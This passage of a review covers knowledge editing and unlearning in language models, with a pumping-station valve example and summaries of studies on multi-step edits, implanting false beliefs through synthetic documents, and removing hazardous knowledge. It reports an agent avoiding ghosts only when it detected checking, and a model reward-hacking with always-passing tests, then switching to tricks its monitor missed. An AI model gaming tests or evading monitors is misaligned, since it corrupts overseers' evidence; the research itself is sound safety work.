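The gap is wider for questions that need a further step. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, report that after ROME edits, Llama-3-8B got 86.8 per cent of the single steps in MQuAKE's questions right, but only 17.6 per cent of the whole questions. Accumulated errors are unlikely to explain this, because if the errors were independent, the model would still get 57 per cent of four-step questions right. Unedited models also often know both steps of a two-step question but fail to combine them, so editing is not the only cause.

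To find out why, Yao and colleagues studied how models complete sentences such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Early layers identify the country by the end of the phrase about Mathews. Middle layers copy it to the last token of the sentence, and later layers look up its capital there. They tested this account by replacing the country inside the model. For example, in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such replacements worked 85 per cent of the time in Llama-3-8B.

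They then compared questions the model could answer with questions where it could answer each step separately but never combined them. They could read the intermediate answer at the last token in 68 per cent of the successful cases and 18 per cent of the failures. In the failures, the intermediate answer also tended to appear later, around layer 21 of 32 instead of layer 13, which left fewer layers to look up the next fact.

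An edit can cause the same problem if it makes "the pump starts" available only in the last few layers, because the model then has no layers left to work out what a running pump does to the cellar. ROME makes its change much earlier. However, the engineer chooses the new value because it makes the model output the right answer, which doesn't ensure that later layers can use the value to look up another fact.

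Yao and colleagues' method, CaKE, trains the model on small tasks that require the new fact. If the edit concerns Japan's language, a task might temporarily call Japan "the country coloured green" and ask for that country's language. CaKE raised the score on whole questions to 57.3 per cent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found that edited models sometimes give the new answer and then contradict it. For example, a response might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, go on to describe the tower, and conclude that it is in Paris. Their method, CODE, adds a story that explains the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower. It gives the unedited model this story and has it answer questions about the new fact, then trains a copy of the model to produce similar reasoning and answers without the story. The table gives their results for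 Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The last column shows how often models contradicted the new answer after giving it. The researchers measured this on the set of two-step cases, but with single-step questions.

| Method | Two-step questions right | Four-step questions right | New answer taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 3.5 | 24.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 61.0 | 6.5 |
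| CaKE | 69.3 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| CODE with CaKE-style training tasks | 79.3 | 78.0 | 3.2 |

An edit can therefore have consequences several steps away. But these results don't show that all the model's reasoning used a single stored item. CaKE trains the model on uses of the fact as well as the fact itself. CODE trains the model to write out its reasoning, so it can read the new fact from its own text when it takes the next step.

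The story's effect also varied between models. Without the story, two-step accuracy fell from 67.0 to 14.8 per cent in Llama but only from 75.3 to 62.0 per cent in another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. But Qwen retracted its new answers in 54.4 per cent of cases without the story, up from 5.8 per cent with it. After 90 edits with CaKE, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72 to 39 per cent (not shown in the table), while CODE left it almost unchanged.

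Li and colleagues argue that overwriting isolated facts is bound to produce such conflicts. To support this, they put the new answer at the start of an unedited model's reply. The model, Qwen, went on to contradict that answer 95.6 per cent of the time, but only 6.6 per cent of the time when it was first given a story explaining the change. The high rate is unsurprising, because without the story the model had no reason to accept a false answer. The test shows what happens when one sentence changes and everything around it stays the same, as in Dennett's example of Tom and his brother in Cleveland. It doesn't show that every edit to the weights must leave a model in that position.

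### From the outcome back to the action

Someone who wants to start the pump has to work back from the outcome to the action. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse", in which language models that learn that A is B often can't answer that B is A. A model that has learned "turning the red valve starts the pump" might therefore fail when asked which control starts the pump.

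One would expect this if a model stores facts as links from keys to values. The four-weight memory described earlier turns a valve's key into an outcome, and finding the valve from the outcome would take a different calculation. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. ROME attaches the new value to the subject's name, so it has an effect when "red valve" appears in the question, but "Which control starts the pump?" doesn't contain those words.

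Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, compared editing in standard models with editing in diffusion language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. On a test of reverse questions, published editing methods for standard models improved accuracy by less than three percentage points. A new method for diffusion models raised accuracy from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in one model and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in another. But the method installs separate associations for the two directions, so the improvement doesn't show that these models have one item that serves both. An engineer may have to make two edits to change what looks like a single fact.

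A model that can only predict outcomes from actions can still plan by predicting what each control would do in turn, like the computer that simulates the station's pipes. Editing what it predicts for an action would then be enough to change the plan. If the model instead goes straight from the goal to a familiar action, it will keep choosing the control it used before the edit.

### A ring that comes apart

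An edit can also change too much. Nishi and colleagues studied this in a small transformer trained on an artificial world of 2,048 things. The things stand in a ring, like the rooms in the earlier example, and also in two other rings that order them differently. The model was trained on random walks through the rings, which showed it each thing's neighbours up to four places away in both directions. Its activations for the things also formed a ring, so it had learned more than a list of these facts.

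When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to change one fact, the ring in the activations became distorted, and in some cases it was destroyed. The model then made mistakes about facts the edit had not targeted, and it became worse at inferring facts it had never seen stated. The further the edit moved a thing from its original place, the greater the distortion. They call this representation shattering. They found something similar in pretrained language models, which tend to represent the days of the week as a ring.

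Knowledge with a shared structure ought to produce the best ripple effects, but it is also at risk of shattering. If one arrangement supports thousands of facts, an edit that changes the arrangement consistently will update them all, but an edit that moves one item without adjusting the rest will damage the facts that depended on its position. Nishi and colleagues used methods that were not designed to preserve the ring, so it may still be possible to edit such knowledge.

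Later methods are designed to preserve this kind of structure. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes along the directions in which a model's activations usually vary most. After 500 edits, models edited this way stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of their original scores on most general tasks, while models edited with other methods collapsed after 100 to 200 edits.

It is also unclear what a perfect edit to a ring would do. Suppose that the clockwise door of room 1 used to lead to room 2 and now leads to room 3. If the five rooms still form a ring, six different orders fit the new fact:

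- 1, 3, 2, 4, 5
- 1, 3, 4, 2, 5
- 1, 3, 4, 5, 2
- 1, 3, 2, 5, 4
- 1, 3, 5, 2, 4
- 1, 3, 5, 4, 2

One might prefer the order that changes the fewest facts about where the clockwise doors lead. But each of the first three orders changes three of the five doors, so this rule doesn't settle the matter either. (The other three orders change all five.)

Peter Hase and others argued in 2024 that this difficulty affects editing in general, because nobody has a clear account of what should follow from an edit. Nishi and colleagues give an example from basketball. If an edit makes Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, the league's most valuable player in 1998, it is unclear whether the model should also be changed so that Jordan's team missed the finals that year, or so that Miller played for Jordan's team.

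The edit "turning the red valve starts the pump" is similarly ambiguous. If a plumber refitted the station last week, an old logbook entry of "turned red valve, pump stopped" is still true. If the valve has always started the pump, the entry is a mistake. The edit also leaves open what stops the pump now. Anyone who writes a test of ripple effects has to assume answers to such questions, and a model could fail the test because its answers fit a different but equally reasonable assumption.

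This uncertainty has limits. Once a model has learned that turning the valve starts the pump, it should not recommend turning the valve to stop the pump, regardless of how the valve came to work that way. Paraphrases, short inferences and choices of action are therefore fairer tests of an edit than questions about the valve's history.

### Documents that take the new fact for granted

Another way to deal with the uncertainty is to describe in detail the world in which the new fact holds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for 24 false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs that included background and likely consequences. They used a language model to turn these into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. They then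 trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They compared it with AlphaEdit and with prompting, in which they put arguments for the false fact in the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged.

Their measure of "belief depth" has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The second, robustness, is whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over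 four turns. The third is whether the model's activations for the false statement resemble those for statements it has good reason to treat as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of the fact, but the model did not use the rest coherently. Prompted models used the fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents used it and usually defended it, even citing details from the invented background. Longer reasoning before answering did not consistently weaken the fact. One model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

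The method worked least well with facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues prompted it to criticise a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. The method worked better with technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and with false reports of recent events. By this standard, the effect of one valve in one pumping station would be an easy case, because hardly anything else the model has learned makes the new outcome implausible.

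Tests of activations gave mixed results. An ordinary probe, trained on true and false statements about general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted facts as true after both prompting and document training. Slocum and colleagues then used a smaller model to train a stricter probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It succeeded with most of the falsehoods, but failed with all the events dated after the end of the model's original training data and with three of the five false facts about earlier events. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe might be responding to peculiarities of the synthetic documents.

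The comparison with AlphaEdit is also somewhat uneven. AlphaEdit changes short statements with a subject and an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into many single-sentence edits. And since the documents spelled out some of the fact's consequences, the model may have learned some of these directly instead of inferring them from the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that using varied documents did much to help the model generalize the fact. The model may have had to connect the fact with each context separately, or the variety may have helped it form one item that works in all of them. To find out which, researchers would have to leave one kind of consequence out of every document and test the model on it.

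Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to separating the fact from its consequences. They trained a single model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. They then used the same place for a fact the model had never seen, and asked about it. They counted an answer only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training facts and 86 per cent with 10,000.

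For most kinds of fact, this model drew consequences and made estimates from the new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact alone. It was more likely to back down when a user objected, and in practical tasks such as debugging code it more often cited the prompt as its source. Yet on some tests the two models behaved almost alike, even though one had the fact in its weights and the other had only learned to rely on whatever fact appeared in the marked place in the prompt. Ripple effects therefore show that many answers depend on the new fact, but not whether that fact is in the weights or the prompt.

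### Saying and doing

A model's answers may also be a poor guide to its actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues describe language models that state which action is best and then take another. An engineer who checked an edit to such a model only by asking questions could wrongly conclude that it had worked, when the model might still act on its old knowledge and turn the red valve in an emergency stop.

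*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a related gap in agents that work with computer files. In one experiment, an agent wrote out its reasoning about a file that was either locked or unlocked, then reached a plan. The researchers altered the description of the file in that reasoning but left the plan in place. The model's internal record of whether the file was locked moved towards the altered version, but its next command almost never changed to match. Across two models, the decision whether to move the file changed in only one pair of cases.

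The agent seems to have relied on the conclusion it had already written down. The premise changed but the plan based on it did not, which is a simple example of the problem with stored conclusions. The experiment changed text rather than weights, and only after the agent had made its plan, so it doesn't show how the agent would have planned with the changed premise from the start. But an agent that keeps notes or old plans could go on acting on an outdated fact even after a perfect edit to its weights.

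The practical tasks of Slocum and colleagues are the closest test so far of whether an edited model acts on a new outcome. Models trained on documents used the false baking temperature when they wrote code for the oven, although the task looked nothing like the documents. Models edited with AlphaEdit had trouble with such tasks. Setting an oven to 450°F because cakes turn out well at that temperature is fairly close to using knowledge of what an action leads to. But one could also describe the fact as a rule about what to do, like the appliance expert's rule about the plug, and a model that had learned only "set the oven to 450°F" would write the same code.

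Giving a model two opposite goals would show whether an edit changed what the model expects an action to do or only a rule about when to take it. Suppose a model controls a pumping station, and an edit teaches it that the red valve starts the pump rather than stopping it. If the edit changed only a rule about stopping the pump, the model will no longer use the valve to stop the pump, but it won't begin using it to start the pump either. If the edit changed what the model expects the valve to do, its choices should change for both goals. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger ran a test of this kind.

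## Can knowledge of what an action leads to be removed?

Suppose the operators of the pumping station want their language model to lose the fact that turning the red valve stops the pump, because a saboteur might ask for it. They could want the model to stop saying what the valve does, or to stop acting on the fact, so that it never turns the valve to stop the pump. They could also want the model to stop containing the fact, so that nobody can extract it from the weights by any means.

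A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. A chatbot that refuses questions about the valve may still write a maintenance schedule that has someone turn it at the right moment. A model that neither mentions the valve nor uses the fact about it may still have that fact in its weights. A developer who keeps the weights private and monitors every request might settle for the first two aims. Anyone who publishes the weights needs the third, because other people can then train the model as they like.

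Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the third aim an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the answer had been different, the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Nothing in the weights should favour 1948 over 1949.

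### Why absence is hard to show

An engineer who replaces a fact can check for the new answer, which should turn up wherever the fact matters. Removing a fact leaves no new answer to check for, so she has to test the removal by trying to extract the fact. One successful attempt shows that the removal failed, but even a hundred unsuccessful attempts don't prove that the fact is gone.

Wrong answers also don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Suppose the station has 200 controls and someone asks the model which one stops the pump. A model with no information about the controls would give each a probability of 1/200. Training error is usually measured by the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, so this model's loss would be about 5.3. If unlearning pushes the probability of the red valve, the right answer, down to 0.0001, the loss rises to 9.2, which is worse than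 having no information. Anyone who noticed that the model always ranked the red valve last would have found the answer. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the model still contains the fact, because a different control would have ranked last if a different control stopped the pump.

A model can also score points on a test without having the knowledge being tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a widely used test of hazardous biology with four options per question. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version of the test they did not show the options together.

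The best comparison is with a model that was never trained on the fact, because its score shows how well a model can do with only guessing and general knowledge. But building one means repeating the original training, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

### Raising the loss and disturbing the activations

Unlearning methods usually start from two collections of text, a "forget set" with examples of what the model should lose and a "retain set" with examples of what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three methods. Gradient difference trains the model to minimise

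loss = −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the text about the valve less likely while keeping other text as likely as before. Nothing in the formula stops training once the model no longer knows what the valve does, so it can overshoot, as in the example of the 200 controls. A second method, maximising entropy, avoids this by training the model to give every possible next word the same probability on the forget set.

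The third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal activations. Training pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. After "turning the red valve", the later layers would receive something close to noise.

None of these formulas refers to the weights that store the fact, so training may lower the loss as much by blocking the fact on its way to the output as by erasing it. In the earlier five-layer example, further training that weakened the change to the last layer would bring back "Seattle" without reteaching the model where the Space Needle is.

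### What further training brings back

In the simplest relearning test, researchers retrain the model on the facts it was supposed to lose and measure how quickly it recovers them. But retraining also teaches the facts, so quick recovery doesn't prove that they were still stored. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger divided the removed facts into two groups that couldn't be inferred from each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. If its score on the second group rose, those facts must have still been in the weights.

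Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, at strengths that reduced its accuracy on other questions by no more than 5 per cent. After the further training, the unlearned models were at least 88 per cent as accurate on the untaught facts as the original model given the same training. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other questions fell to 25 per cent, further training still recovered much of the knowledge that RMU had hidden.

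The untaught facts probably came back because the methods had suppressed all the facts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for some undid it for the rest. In Davies's terms, the suppression had a common cause, whether or not the facts did. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could miss facts if a method hid each one separately, in a different part of the network. They tried a harder case in which a model learned invented birthdays in the first half of its layers, then learned to hide only some of them using just the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the test raised it back to 83 per cent.

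Recently added facts were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays in the ordinary way and then removed them. With two of the three removal methods, less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy could be recovered. Experiments that teach a model new facts to remove them may therefore overstate how well a method would work on facts from the original training.

Later tests still find that methods applied after training can be undone. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 paper, says that studies continue to show that unlearning is fragile.

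### The same answers from different weights

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearning would last if it produced exactly the right behaviour. They trained a network with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second network on the English alone, to represent ideal unlearning of Korean. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the ideal one's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they went on to train both on Korean, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster than the ideal one. They found the same with networks trained on arithmetic that were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

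This experiment shows that a model's answers reveal little about what it contains. Before the Korean training, an observer who studied only outputs would have found the same dispositions in both networks. A dispositionalist could reply that the networks did differ in one disposition, since one was disposed to learn Korean quickly. That reply is consistent, but it means that a network's dispositions include how it would respond to training, which no list of questions and answers covers.

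Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to imitate the ideal one. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal network did. Training on the ideal network's outputs had taught it English but not Korean, which suggested a method of removal. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh network on the outputs of the unlearned one, which is called distillation. The fresh network learns to behave like the old one but doesn't inherit its weights, where unwanted knowledge can stay hidden. In these experiments it resisted relearning far better than the network it copied, and in some cases nearly as well as one that had never seen the unwanted data.

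Distillation costs about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned network instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network restarts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data did. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining needed, and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

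The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge. The removal lasted longer than with unlearning alone, but the model's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, an amount equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data. A distilled network also cannot outperform its teacher. Distillation helped less in arithmetic, where RMU had left the teacher only 62 per cent accurate at the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep.

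### Leaving the fact out of the training data

Developers can keep unwanted knowledge out of a model by filtering the text it is trained on. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on hazardous biology, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and tested two versions of the filter. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the other, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

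When the test did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the filtered subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little training in absolute terms, though collecting suitable text could be expensive.

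They compared their results with work on filtering out toxic text, which has protected models much less well. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of actions includes some of each. What the red valve does may appear in one manual, but the expectation that closing a valve stops a flow must come from a vast number of ordinary texts, and no filter could remove it without removing most of what the model knows about plumbing.

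O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, hoping they would override the true facts. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the documents were too disconnected to give the models a coherent false belief, unlike the detailed invented worlds of Slocum and colleagues.

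### Choosing where a network puts its knowledge

Filtering fails when the filter misses documents. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets the network learn the unwanted material but controls which weights learn it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Here, each change is multiplied by a number m that depends on both the weight and the example:

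change in weight = −(step size) × m × (slope of the loss for that weight)

For a document about the valve, the developer can set m to 1 for a small reserved group of weights and to 0 for all the others. After training, she sets the reserved weights to zero. With this method, the developer chooses where the knowledge will be stored before the network learns it. Researchers who look for knowledge in a finished network have had little success using the locations they find to guide edits or unlearning.

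The method also captures some of what the network learns from unlabelled documents. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one activation in a language model, and found that "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had become linked to the same activation. They call this absorption. In their explanation, the labelled examples train the reserved weights to do something that also helps predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so the other weights learn less from them. In a test of removing knowledge of children's stories about trees and forests, routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the stories lacked labels.

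Early versions also damaged performance on ordinary text. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates for twenty virology-related words to a reserved region, then deleted that region. Loss at first rose by 1.94 on ordinary text and by 1.69 on virology text. After a short repair on ordinary text and a small relearning test, the remaining increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on virology text, so the deletion had harmed performance on virology more, but not by a wide margin.

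In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. After deleting the reserved weights, they measured how much further training was needed to bring the model's loss on biology back to that of a model trained normally on all the text.

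| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 |
| Routing biology to reserved weights | 350 | 92 |

Removal by routing withstood relearning for as long as removal by the strict filter, and the routed model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Routing slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent. The routed model's resistance to relearning may come partly from being slightly weaker overall, because in the later stages it resisted no better than a weakly filtered model that Shilov and colleagues had stopped training early to match its overall ability.

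They measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the weights outside the reserved region learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled tokens. This share fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion weights. For each restricted subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, they add a small module to every layer and train it only on text about that subject and some general text that keeps the rest of the network stable. An operator can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. One training run replaced five separately filtered models and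 used a fifth of the compute. With a module off, the model resisted a limited amount of further training about as well as a filtered model and better than one unlearned afterwards. The gap in ability between models with and without the restricted data widened as the models grew, and switching modules off remained about as effective as filtering.

All these networks are transformers that store what they learn across many weights, much like the ones in which RMU's removals did not last, but they were trained differently. Whether a body of knowledge can be separated from the rest therefore depends partly on training. Hinton and colleagues had allowed for modules of this kind in 1986. Within the 64 reserved units, biological facts may still be just as entangled with one another. To make the fact about the red valve separable on its own, a developer would have to decide before training to give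 it its own weights, and label enough text about it.

### Deleting a learned behaviour

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions. Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, routing what it learned from reaching each one to a separate module. Using only the diamond module, the agent headed for diamonds, even when as few as 1 per cent of training episodes had labels showing which object it had reached. By contrast, an agent trained with a penalty for reaching ghosts learned to avoid them when it could detect that someone was checking, and to approach nearby ones when nobody was.

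Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did something similar with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return one program containing its solution and another that tested it. It was rewarded if the solution passed this test, so it could cheat by returning a test that always passes. A monitor detected this trick but missed others. When Ward and colleagues penalised the detected cheating, the model switched to a trick that the monitor missed and used it in about 26 per cent of its attempts.

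They then left the reward unchanged and added two groups of new units to the network. One group learned from every attempt, and the other learned only from attempts the monitor had not flagged. With both groups in place, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After they deleted the group that had learned from every attempt, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When both groups had learned from every attempt, deleting the same units left the model cheating in about 22 per cent of attempts.

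This is good evidence that a developer can stop a model from acting on something it has learned, but not that the model no longer contains the knowledge. The starting model already cheated 4.7 per cent of the time, and Ward and colleagues froze its original weights throughout, so whatever those weights held about replacing a test was still there after the deletion. They mostly deleted the stronger tendency to cheat that the rewards had added. Similarly, the ghost module may have contained only a rule for walking towards ghosts. If someone deleted the red valve from a controller in this way, the controller would stop turning the valve, but it might still correctly predict what happens when a visitor turns it.

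### Working out the deleted fact again

Even a perfect deletion can fail if the model can infer the fact from what remains, as the earlier database example showed. Suppose an engineer deletes "turning the valve stops the pump" but keeps "turning the valve shuts the fuel line" and "the pump needs fuel". The deleted fact still follows from the other two.

Distributed storage doesn't prevent the inference. Take a matrix memory like the earlier one, but with four-number patterns that do not overlap:

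- valve turned: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- fuel line shut: (1, −1, 1, −1)
- pump stopped: (1, 1, −1, −1)

The following sixteen weights store three links, from the valve to the fuel line, from the fuel line to the pump, and directly from the valve to the pump:

W = [[0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25], [0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25], [−0.75, −0.25, −0.75, −0.25]]

Given "valve turned", the memory recalls (2, 0, 0, −2), which is the sum of "fuel line shut" and "pump stopped". To delete the direct link, the engineer subtracts 0.25 from every weight in the top two rows and adds 0.25 to every weight in the bottom two:

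W = [[0.5, 0, 0.5, 0], [0, −0.5, 0, −0.5], [0, 0.5, 0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0]]

She has changed all sixteen weights and deleted only one item. Given "valve turned", the memory now recalls (1, −1, 1, −1), "fuel line shut", with no trace of the pump. But if she feeds that answer back in as the next input, the memory recalls (1, 1, −1, −1), "pump stopped", so the deleted fact can still be recovered in two steps, as it could in the database.

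Deeb and Roger's definition shows why a better method of deletion would not help. If turning the valve did not stop the pump, then either the valve would not shut the fuel line or the pump would not need fuel. The weights of a model that keeps both facts would have been different in either case, so they still carry information about the deleted answer. The engineer also has to delete one of these facts or the model's ability to combine them, and each has other uses. For example, a model that doesn't know the valve shuts the fuel line can't recommend turning it during a fuel fire. Cloud and colleagues describe the same difficulty on a larger scale. Much of the knowledge needed to misuse biology is ordinary biology, and they say that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

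A test that asks for an immediate answer can miss the problem. Yao and colleagues found that language models often know two facts but fail to combine them in a single pass. Models do better when they write out their reasoning, so a model might fail when asked for an immediate answer about the valve but succeed when allowed to think about the fuel. Removal that is sufficient for one model might also be insufficient for a later one that reasons better from the same facts.

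General knowledge can also make up for missing examples without a clear chain of premises. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories after filtering out those about deadlines. It predicted deadline stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65 per cent of the way through its training. Their modular model, with its deadline module turned off, matched the unfiltered model at 61 per cent. Much of this performance probably comes from grammar and vocabulary, but it shows how much a model can do on a subject excluded from its training.

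### Facts that nothing else implies

A model cannot re-derive every fact about actions, because many are accidents of how somebody built or discovered something. General knowledge of pumps is not enough to work out which of the station's 200 controls shuts the fuel line. Identifying it takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. If the model has learned from a plan of the pipes that only eight of the controls are near the fuel tank, it needs 3 more bits, and one guess in eight will be right. An engineer can therefore estimate how much of a removed fact the model can still infer from its remaining knowledge.

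To remove a fact like this, she has to delete the statement about the pump and the few that amount to the same thing, such as the one about the fuel line. The model can keep its general principles and its knowledge of fuel. Deeb and Roger built their tests from facts of this kind. After training on other people's birthdays, a model that had never learned the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on a four-option test, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Dangerous procedures often rely both on principles that any useful model of chemistry must keep and on details that somebody had to establish by experiment, and removal is most likely to work on the details.

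A model can also get a specialised fact from outside. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking is a method applied after training that diverts the activations for harmful text, much as RMU does. It made it harder for models to use such passages, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. An agent can also find out what its actions do by trying them. One that has lost all trace of the red valve, but still has access to the station's controls, can recover the fact by trying each control in turn, in at most 200 attempts.
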